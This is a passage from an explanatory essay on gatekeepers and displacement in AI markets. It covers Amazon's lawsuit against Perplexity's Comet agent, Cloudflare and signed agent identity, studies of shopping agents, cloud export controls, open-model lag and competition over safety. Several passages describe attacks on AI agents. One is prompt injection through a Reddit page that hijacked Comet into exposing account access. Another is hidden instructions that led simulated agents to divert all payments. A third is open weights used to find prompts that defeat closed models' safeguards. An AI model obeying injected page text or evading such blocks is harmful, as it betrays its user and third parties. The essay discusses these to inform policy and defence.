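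Buyers may prefer cards for this reason, which would reward card companies commercially for careful checks, much as S&P's strict ratings won business from strong insurers. Sellers may prefer irreversible payments. Shoppers are also cautious about agents in general. In a survey that ACI Worldwide commissioned, only 7% of fashion shoppers in the US and UK said they would let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even under conditions set in advance.

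Some legal duties apply to both kinds of payment. US sanctions bind banks, card networks, Coinbase and Circle, so a sanctioned buyer can't lawfully get around a bank's refusal by switching to USDC. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, subjects stablecoin issuers to anti-money-laundering rules similar to those for banks. Issuers must also be technically able to freeze or reject payments, and must do so when lawfully ordered. For sanctions, then, the law sets the kind of common minimum that Varian's analysis supports.

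That minimum will be hard to enforce on very small payments. TRM Labs warns that agents' payments fall below almost every threshold for value and above almost every threshold for number, so controls built for people miss them on both measures. For example, an agent could pay for a $5,000 file in 50,000 instalments of 10 cents. A bank's software might stop so many payments from one card, but a facilitator would expect that pattern from an ordinary customer buying data by the record.

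## Shopping agents and the shops that refuse them

An online shop is the only gatekeeper for its own orders. If Amazon refuses an order for a kettle, no rival can approve it, but the customer can usually buy a similar kettle elsewhere. A shop can also refuse a customer's agent and still sell to the customer, who only has to order without the agent. Amazon has been trying to stop the assistant built into Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, from shopping there for its users.

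### Amazon against Perplexity

A Comet user might ask the assistant to find a 12-pack of batteries on Amazon. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The browser then carries out the instructions using the user's Amazon account.

Amazon's lawyer set out the company's complaints in a letter of 31 October 2025 (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to the letter, Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts in November 2024, and had agreed to stop until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet operating in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked Comet. Within 24 hours, according to Amazon, Perplexity had released a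 version that the block didn't stop.

Perplexity responded in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that accused Amazon of "litigious bullying" to keep people from choosing their own assistants. Amazon sued on 4 November. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports that Amazon compared Perplexity in its complaint to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick.

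The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law, both of which forbid accessing computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Search Engine Journal explains that she treated the customer's consent and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements, so a customer who gave Comet a password had met only the first. About a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and the ban never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

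On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. The judges reasoned that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

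Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a judge narrowed the new suit but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the assistant connects to Amazon, so it might not cover a mobile version that connected differently. For now, Amazon has no injunction against Comet, and no court has finally decided the case.

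### What the ruling left of Amazon's gate

The Ninth Circuit held only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two hacking laws. It did not order Amazon to give agents access, and it said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court added in a footnote, quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

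Those terms are awkward to enforce, though, because Amazon's contract is with the customer, and the direct remedy would be to close the customer's account or sue them. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technical blog Educated Guesswork, points out that websites would understandably rather hold one software company responsible than pursue each user. A shop's power to refuse agents therefore depends partly on whether courts let it act against the companies that make them.

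Amazon also still uses technical blocks. In September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Neither company has published figures on how many Muse users then bought from Amazon themselves, bought elsewhere or gave up.

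### Security and advertising

Amazon has a real security concern. An AI model receives a web page and its user's instructions as one stream of text, so a dishonest page can include text that the model follows as an instruction. Nobody has a complete defence against this attack, called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led the assistant to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. A hijacked agent on Amazon could buy things its owner didn't want, or post fake reviews that would mislead shoppers who had never used an agent.

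But Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit. Every browser has security flaws, thieves have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers, and Amazon doesn't usually sue browser makers over their bugs. The post openly favors browsers that serve their users, but the comparison is fair.

Advertising gives Amazon another reason to object. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Many of these ads are "sponsored" products near the top of the search results, which an agent can ignore. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Amazon's letter instead stressed that Comet might miss the best price or fail to offer the option of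 adding an item to an existing delivery. Those are real drawbacks for customers, but anyone who dislikes them can stop using Comet.

A shop profits from refusing agents if enough of their owners then buy from it in person. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amazon earns $5 from each sale and another $3 from advertising when a person does the browsing. If it admits agents, it earns $5 per order. If it refuses them and a share s of the customers buy elsewhere, it earns an average of $8(1 − s) per intended order, which is more than $5 as long as s is below 37.5%. A shop with loyal customers can therefore earn more by refusing agents because of the ad revenue, even if the refusal makes nobody safer. If more than 37.5% of customers would buy elsewhere, the shop would earn more by admitting agents.

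Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its demand that they leave. A shop that knows which orders come from a particular agent can watch for signs of hijacking and stop that agent if something goes wrong. But it can also use that knowledge to exclude agents that ignore its ads. The same rule can therefore serve both safety and revenue, as with Apple's control over iPhone apps. Amazon accuses both Comet and Muse of concealing themselves, so neither case shows whether safety or revenue is the motive. A better test would be whether Amazon admits an agent that identifies itself, has strong protection against prompt injection and ignores sponsored products.

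### The case for agents that answer to their users

Engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it is supposed to act for the person using it. People already use browsers to block ads, translate pages or have them read aloud, without asking each website's permission. Educated Guesswork argues that a shopping assistant is another such feature, and that it could give ordinary people some of the help executives get from a personal assistant. If a shop could use its terms to decide which software its visitors use, another site could ban ad blockers the same way and sue their makers.

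Others supported Perplexity for reasons that had little to do with shopping. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which asked the court to reverse the ban. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that journalists and researchers who study online platforms also use automated tools in accounts whose owners have volunteered access, so a law that let Amazon exclude Comet could let a social network exclude them.

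Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which are expected to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that its maker runs as a service better than it fits a tool the customer controls, and Comet has features of both. Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that Comet's assistant stops working if it loses its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's own computer, and that Amazon would probably object just as much. The post concedes that traffic from a user's computer doesn't prove that the user is directing it, because the company behind the browser can change what the software does.

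An agent may also serve its maker at the user's expense. In November 2026, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it recorded the addresses of websites they visited even after they turned off the setting that allowed this. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that Perplexity did not immediately comment. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, people need protection from their own agents as well as from shops.

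### Cloudflare's gate in front of many shops

Amazon can afford to build its own defences, while many smaller shops hire a company such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare receives visitors' requests first and passes them on, blocks them or asks for further proof, according to rules that the site's owner can adjust. By its own count, Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. An owner who finds it too strict, too lax or too expensive can move to a competitor such as Akamai or Fastly.

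So Cloudflare's position is contestable for the shop but not for the agent, which has to pass whichever screening company the shop has hired. In a New York emissions test, by contrast, the driver picks the garage. Because the shop chooses, competition among screening companies should push them towards what shops want. Shops want protection from fraud and overloaded servers, but they also want sales, so a shop that loses honest customers to false refusals has reason to ask for looser screening.

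The shop's interest can still differ from the public's. A data broker selling stolen customer records would want to keep investigators out and let buyers' agents in. Cloudflare could refuse to serve the broker, but a competitor might accept it.

Because Cloudflare serves many sites, one of its decisions can affect an agent's access to all of them. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of fetching pages from sites that had refused its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawling with an assistant that fetches a page when a user asks for it. They disagreed about whether a request should be treated as coming from the user or from the software's maker, a question Amazon took to court months later.

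### What a signed identity proves

A site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to tell them apart. Any program can claim another agent's name, so Cloudflare and others have backed a method called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests. Visa's protocol for shopping agents builds on the same idea.

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private and a public key, as a website does for its certificate, and publishes the public one at its own web address.
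2. When the agent contacts a shop, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the shop's address and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches and is still valid.
4. The shop applies its own rule, for example to let this company's agents browse but not buy.

Because the signature covers the shop's address and expires quickly, someone who copies it can't use it at another shop or much later. It shows that whoever holds the private key signed this request for this shop, but not that the user wanted the purchase, that the agent understood the instructions, or that the company behind the agent is honest. An agent controlled by a prompt injection would still produce a valid signature for an order its user never intended.

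Signatures are still useful because they let shops judge an agent by its past conduct. If many orders signed with one company's key are fraudulent, a shop can refuse that company without refusing every agent. This works only if abandoning a bad reputation means losing something valuable. A company that has spent years getting onto the lists of many large shops has much more to lose than one that can publish a new key under a new name tomorrow.

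An agent that identifies itself with a signature is easier to refuse, so if shops use signatures mainly to refuse agents, honest companies will regret signing. Shops would get more honest identification if they offered signed agents something in return, such as fewer false refusals.

### How cheap it is for software to try another shop

Economists have a simple model of how long a buyer should keep looking. Suppose shops' prices for a blender are spread evenly between $80 and $120, and a buyer already has an offer at price p. One more quote saves the buyer (p − 80)²/80 dollars on average, so the buyer should get one only if that saving exceeds the cost of getting the quote.

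| Cost of one more quote | Stop looking at | Average number of quotes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 of a person's time | $100 or less | 2 |
| 5 cents of computing | $82 or less | 20 |

After a refusal, if approval is worth $100 to the requester and each attempt costs $5, trying another gatekeeper is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is at least 5%. At 5 cents an attempt, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. Software that cuts the cost of an attempt this far could therefore bring the diversion share close to one.

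Some switching costs would remain even for an agent with accounts at several shops. Its owner may have paid for free delivery at one shop or trust that shop to handle returns. Agents' makers may also steer purchases towards shops that pay them a commission.

### How agents searched in simulated markets

The agents that researchers tested in 2025 searched much less than would be best in the blender model. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents looked for businesses that could supply the particular restaurant meals or home repairs their customers wanted, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. Bansal and colleagues measured how well the customers did as the total value of the needs their agents met minus what they paid.

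The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them a short list of good matches, but did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit with OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from about 2,000 to about 1,400. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

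The study is also relevant to Amazon's security argument. When dishonest businesses put hidden instructions in their messages, some models sent all of the customers' payments to those businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. This difference is a reason to screen agents individually rather than treat them all as equally dangerous.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) examined how agents choose from a single page. Its test system, ACES, shows an agent a mock shop and asks it to buy something. Allouah and colleagues randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to see which of these affected the agent's choice. All the models they tested favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns. The agents responded to prices and ratings in roughly the direction a person would, though some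 responded far more strongly than others.

The agents were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" label and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed. Their aversion to sponsored products supports Perplexity's explanation of why Amazon would dislike agents, since a label that puts buyers off is worth little to an advertiser. Endorsements give a shop another way to influence agents. Sellers could also influence them by having another AI agent make small changes to a product's description, which sometimes increased the product's share of sales substantially.

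Both studies show that an agent may not search thoroughly even when searching takes little effort. They used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Model makers could also instruct an agent to collect several offers before it buys.

### Why the first offer matters to a gatekeeper

Displacement can occur whenever an agent keeps trying after a refusal, even if it never compares gatekeepers. An agent that takes the first offer will keep trying, because a refusal is not an offer it can accept. It behaves exactly like the requester in the side-by-side model, who stops at the first "yes". Taking the first offer therefore does not protect the people in the stolen file once the strict company has refused.

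A strict gatekeeper loses honest customers, and so comes under pressure to lower its standard, mainly if their agents notice that a rival is quicker or refuses less often. Suppose an agent asks two payment companies at once and takes the first acceptance. If the strict company needs three seconds to check a request and the lax one needs one, the lax company gets every request it accepts. The strict company could win back some of this business by checking faster, most easily by checking less.

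No published experiment seems to run strict and lax gatekeeping agents side by side and measure either effect. Neither *Magentic Marketplace* nor ACES includes a gatekeeper meant to refuse harmful requests. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, is open source, so researchers could add a strict and a lax payment agent and give some of the customer agents harmful purchases to make. They could make one payment agent stricter and count how many of the requests it refuses reach the other. They could also let both agents adjust their standards to earn more and see whether the strict one loosens.

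## Cloud providers and model suppliers

A purchasing agent needs an AI model to decide what to do, and chips to run the model on. Many developers rent the chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon and the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A shop can only stop an agent from buying there, but a cloud or model supplier that refuses the agent's developer can stop the agent from working at all until the developer finds another supplier.

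### The choice of clouds

Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%) together took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), which uses figures from Synergy Research Group. The rest of the market has many sellers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and China's Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX's xAI with 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2% each. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reports that nine neoclouds are now among the 40 largest providers.

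Cloud providers are a contestable bottleneck for someone who needs a few chips for a few hours. Even if each of the 40 largest clouds caught 90% of harmful requests and their errors were independent, a requester who tried all of them would fail only about 1.5% of the time. Large orders are harder to place elsewhere, because fewer providers have thousands of spare chips in one place and contracts of that size take time to negotiate.

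Cloud providers may currently feel less pressure to loosen their screening of customers than the payment companies in the worked example. The cloud market grew by 55% in a year. If demand exceeds the supply of chips, a provider that turns away a doubtful customer loses little business, because it can rent the same chips to someone else. It would lose more if it had idle chips.

### Identity checks for large customers

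A cloud provider often can't see what its customers are computing, so most proposals focus on who the customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require providers to identify the customers who rent the most computing power, much as banks identify account holders. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that providers also keep records, verify what customers claim and sometimes enforce the rules.

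The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took up part of this idea in a rule proposed in January 2024 (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that American cloud providers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and ensure that their foreign resellers also checked identities. Without the reseller requirement, a customer whom Amazon refused could have rented Amazon's chips through a reseller.

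The proposal seems never to have become a binding rule. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that companies need legal clarity before they can report. The bill might help providers that already want to be strict, but it would put no pressure on those that prefer not to look for misuse, and some customers would choose those providers for that reason.

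### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

American export controls on AI chips appear to have caused large-scale displacement. As the United States tightened limits on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but apparently could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began.

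Neither source gives a diversion share. Some of the chips must have served local customers, and smugglers probably took others into China. Still, chip imports rose nearby as sales to China fell, as one would expect if many of the refused buyers had rented chips there instead.

In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements". It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

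The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who supplies a data centre anywhere in the world with advanced chips under US export controls needs a licence if the centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

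The rule requires checks at several points in the supply chain. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects data centres to check who owns their customers, and chip suppliers to keep records of those checks. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping the chips. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. Operators who already rent more than the threshold to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A strict data centre in Malaysia is now less likely to lose a customer to a lax one in Thailand, because both need chips from the same few suppliers.

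The threshold applies only to a single data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads, so a customer could apparently stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. This wouldn't suit a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be enough to run many separate AI agents.

The rule also depends on who owns the customer, not on what the customer does. A supplier needs a licence to rent to a Chinese firm that designs medicines, but can rent any amount to a fraud ring based in a country outside the embargo. This fits the rule's purpose of protecting American strategic interests, but such a check wouldn't protect the people in the stolen file.

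Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules had banned such rentals all along. A data centre that loses a big customer may well challenge that interpretation in court.

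### Nvidia as an upper gatekeeper

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has told buyers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Since clouds depend on Nvidia's chips, this makes Nvidia an upper gatekeeper, but a fairly lenient one. A cloud with 10,000 chips could rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, more than six times the number at which the government requires a licence. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, so it has little reason to set a stricter limit than it thinks the law will soon require.

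Nvidia's influence over cloud providers may also be weakening. The JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit puts Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' future computing agreements at 39%, down from over 80% in 2023 to 2025, as developers turn to their own chips and other suppliers. If that continues, a refusal by Nvidia alone will matter less. The government's rule doesn't depend on Nvidia's share, because it covers any maker's advanced chips that fall under US export law. But it has little effect on a data centre that can operate without American technology.

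Access to chips also affects the supply of models. US officials have alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and Moonshot reportedly then sought access to such chips in Europe. Anyone can download Moonshot's models, and models like these are the main alternative for people whom OpenAI or Anthropic refuses.

### How long a model company's refusal lasts

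A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or approves, so the developer can refuse a request or ban a customer. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. A closed-model company's refusal therefore stops a customer only until someone publishes an open model that can do the same thing.

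Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The practical lag may be longer than these estimates, because an open model that matches a closed one on a set of tests may still do worse at long, messy tasks.

Suppose a new ability would be useful to criminals for two years, and every closed-model company refuses to provide it. If an equally good open model appears after four months and everyone switches to it, the refusals prevent 17% of the misuse. If it appears after seven months, they prevent 29%. If only half of the refused users can or will run an open model and the rest give up, the refusals prevent 58% even with a four-month lag. Running a large model takes money and some skill, so many amateurs may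 never switch, though a well-funded criminal group probably will.

The delay is worth more if people use it to reduce the danger. For example, the developer of a new model that is good at finding software flaws can refuse to help attackers while helping software companies find and fix those flaws, so that fewer remain by the time an open model can find them. For other dangers, such as a model that writes convincing fraudulent letters, there may be nothing comparable to fix in the meantime.

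The lag also matters only for requests that need the newest models. Someone who wants help with a task that last year's models could do can already use an open model. Closed-model companies therefore have no monopoly on that help, and refusing to give it protects almost nobody, though they may still have good reasons to refuse.

Open models can even help requests get past the strict gatekeeper. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to find prompts that defeated the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. This differs from the payments example, where the lax company accepted requests that the strict one refused but did not weaken the strict company's own checks.

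### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition seems to have influenced what model companies promise about their own development. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

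A reasonable argument for the change is that if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, Anthropic would lose customers and influence by pausing but may protect very few people. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. If the developers of open models count as competitors, the four-month lag also means that no company can be much more than four months ahead, so a pledge that required a longer lead would never apply.

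This loosens a company's promise, but not necessarily its conduct. The company might have broken the old pledge anyway, and the new one may describe more honestly what it would do. But the old pledge was unconditional, which gave outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to, whereas now they would first have to argue about the size of its lead.

In the same winter, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US defence department over the limits it sets on the use of its models. A large customer can put more pressure on a supplier than thousands of small ones, especially when it can buy from a rival. The supplier could then be displaced by that rival or loosen its limits. Companies' public statements are weak evidence of either outcome, because two suppliers can announce the same limits and sign contracts that define them differently. Establishing which occurred would require comparing the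 terms one supplier refused with those another accepted.

Competitors can also copy each other's strictness. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. The two AI companies may be in a similar position to the payment companies in the worked example, where each did best by copying the other within a certain range of liability.

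It is still only a pair of promises, and other developers, including those who publish open models, can operate without embedded evaluators. An evaluator who may only observe and report is also not a gatekeeper, although a damaging report could drive away a company's customers or prompt a regulator to step in.

### How a newcomer gains from weaker safety

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how a new AI company could overtake an established one that has far more data. Each company trains a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on a set of examples. For each example, the company can supply either the answer that performs best for users or a different answer that is safest. All users choose the company whose model performs best.

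Each company also has to keep its safety violations below a limit, or its reputation suffers. The established company's limit is stricter, because regulators and the public watch large companies more closely.

Let a be the share of examples with the best-performing answer, and let L measure how far apart performance and safety are. With unlimited data, a company's loss in performance is (1 − a)²L and its safety violation is a²L. The established company therefore has to lower a until a²L is within its safety limit, and more data can't remove the resulting loss in performance. A newcomer with no safety limit can set a to 1, so its only loss comes from a shortage of data. That loss shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is its number of examples.

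The newcomer catches up when the two losses are equal, so the data it needs is proportional to (1 − a)^(−2/ν). Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from research on language models. With that value and L = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Established company's share of safe answers | Its loss in performance | Data the newcomer needs, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 |
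| 20% | 0.04 | about 1/59 |
| 40% | 0.16 | about 1/3,500 |

The theory doesn't specify some constants, so the fractions are rough. But they fall steeply even though the established company has unlimited data.

When the established company has limited data, the newcomer's advantage depends on the amount. If the amount is small, the newcomer has no advantage and needs about as much data as its rival. In a middle range, which Jagadeesan and colleagues describe as fairly narrow, the newcomer needs only eight times more data when the established company has 16 times more. Beyond that range, additional data does almost nothing to help the established company keep the newcomer out.

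A safety limit on the newcomer reduces its advantage. As long as the newcomer's limit is weaker than the established company's, it can enter with a finite amount of data. But each time the gap between the two companies' best possible performance halves, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data, rising to about 15 times or more once the gap is small. If both face the same limit, the newcomer can no longer use weaker safety to make up for having less data.

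Jagadeesan and colleagues see a dilemma for regulators. Closer scrutiny of dominant companies encourages competition, but newcomers enter the market by violating safety more often, which leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". Baumol's hit-and-run entrant has a similar advantage over a careful incumbent, but here customers may see only that the newcomer's model performs better and never notice that it is less safe.

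The result depends heavily on the assumption that safety costs performance. If the safest answer were always the most useful one, the newcomer would gain nothing from weaker safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that only a lack of data holds newcomers back, but real newcomers also need chips and skilled staff. They don't ask whether the newcomer would survive once it grew large enough to attract the same scrutiny, or whether the established company might lower its standard in response. Real users also want different things, so a bank might well pay for a model that is slightly less helpful and much safer.

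The theory also doesn't cover how much harm a careless newcomer would do. With few users, it might do little harm at first, but it could do more if it published its model, because others could then use the model without putting the newcomer's reputation at stake each time.

### One careful supplier or several

If newcomers gain by being less safe, a market with one careful leader might be safer than a competitive one. Vipra and Korinek take this possibility seriously. They argue that the most advanced models tend towards natural monopoly, because a model is expensive to train but cheap to provide to one more customer. Competition might push developers to spend less on safety research and to release models before society has had time to prepare. In that case, a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition". Regulators would also find a few developers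 easier to monitor than many.

If each use of a model does some harm to third parties, a monopolist's high prices may have a benefit, because they reduce how much the model is used. Economists usually count that reduction as a harm of monopoly.

But the argument holds only if the leader is responsible, and Vipra and Korinek doubt that anyone can count on this. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published statements that put safety first, but they also had investors who expected profits. Monopoly profits could pay for faster development of more dangerous models. A rich monopolist could lobby regulators into weakening the rules, and a single flaw in its model could affect every business that used it.

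Their answer is to keep the market open to newcomers while holding the leading developers to high standards, as governments do with public utilities. Jagadeesan and colleagues' result points to a weakness in this plan if the standards bind only the leaders, because newcomers would then have the advantage that the theory describes. Lighter rules for small companies are easier to defend where the rules mainly create paperwork than where they limit dangerous behaviour.

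Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, blame market concentration for much of the haste in releasing models. Developers who expect the winner to take most of the market have a reason to test too little and play down risks so that they can release sooner. Quirke and colleagues would prefer many specialised models, with independent "judge" models to assess them and "routers" to send each question to the most suitable one. Most of these researchers work at Martian, which builds such routers, so they have a commercial interest in that outcome.

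They support the proposal with Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority vote among independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided that each is right more often than not. The theorem does not apply when a requester needs approval from only one of the judges.

A router could therefore make safety better or worse. If it treats a refusal as a poor answer, it will send harmful requests to the laxest model, much as a payment agent may learn to avoid strict routes. But Quirke and colleagues' routers choose from an approved set, and whoever approves the models could exclude those that fail a safety test and so act as an upper gatekeeper for every model that depends on the router for business.

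Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, worry about a different abuse, in which model suppliers pick the winners among companies that build applications. They regard Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant suppliers to these companies, and all three also sell applications of their own. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company behind Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival.

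A similar case followed in 2026. Ramzanali and Wheeler noted in May that SpaceX, which owns xAI, seemed likely to buy the coding company Cursor. After the purchase, OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Both refusals came from scarce suppliers and served the suppliers' own commercial interests. Neither the co-founder's remark nor the event that prompted OpenAI's decision had much to do with protecting third parties.

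Both tools could offer other companies' models, so neither refusal was necessarily fatal. But a programmer who wants Claude in particular doesn't see another model as equally good, and may switch to Anthropic's own tool to get it. A supplier can therefore be contestable for a criminal, who only needs a model that is good enough, but hard to replace for an honest business whose customers insist on the best one. In that case, the supplier can do serious harm to the business by refusing to serve it for commercial reasons, but can do little to stop the criminal by refusing on safety grounds.

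Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws that forbid model suppliers to discriminate unfairly in price, speed or quality, or to cut off customers because they compete. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Such a rule could still let suppliers refuse dangerous customers, though a supplier might then describe a commercial refusal as a safety measure. One test of such a claim is whether the supplier's own application would also have lost access if it had behaved the same way.

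## Auditors the audited firm cannot choose

A garage or rating agency that fears losing customers has a reason to be lenient. A monopoly would remove that fear, and so would assigning each driver at random to one of many garages, because a garage would then lose no customers by being strict. Economists tested random assignment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

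### How factories bought their audits

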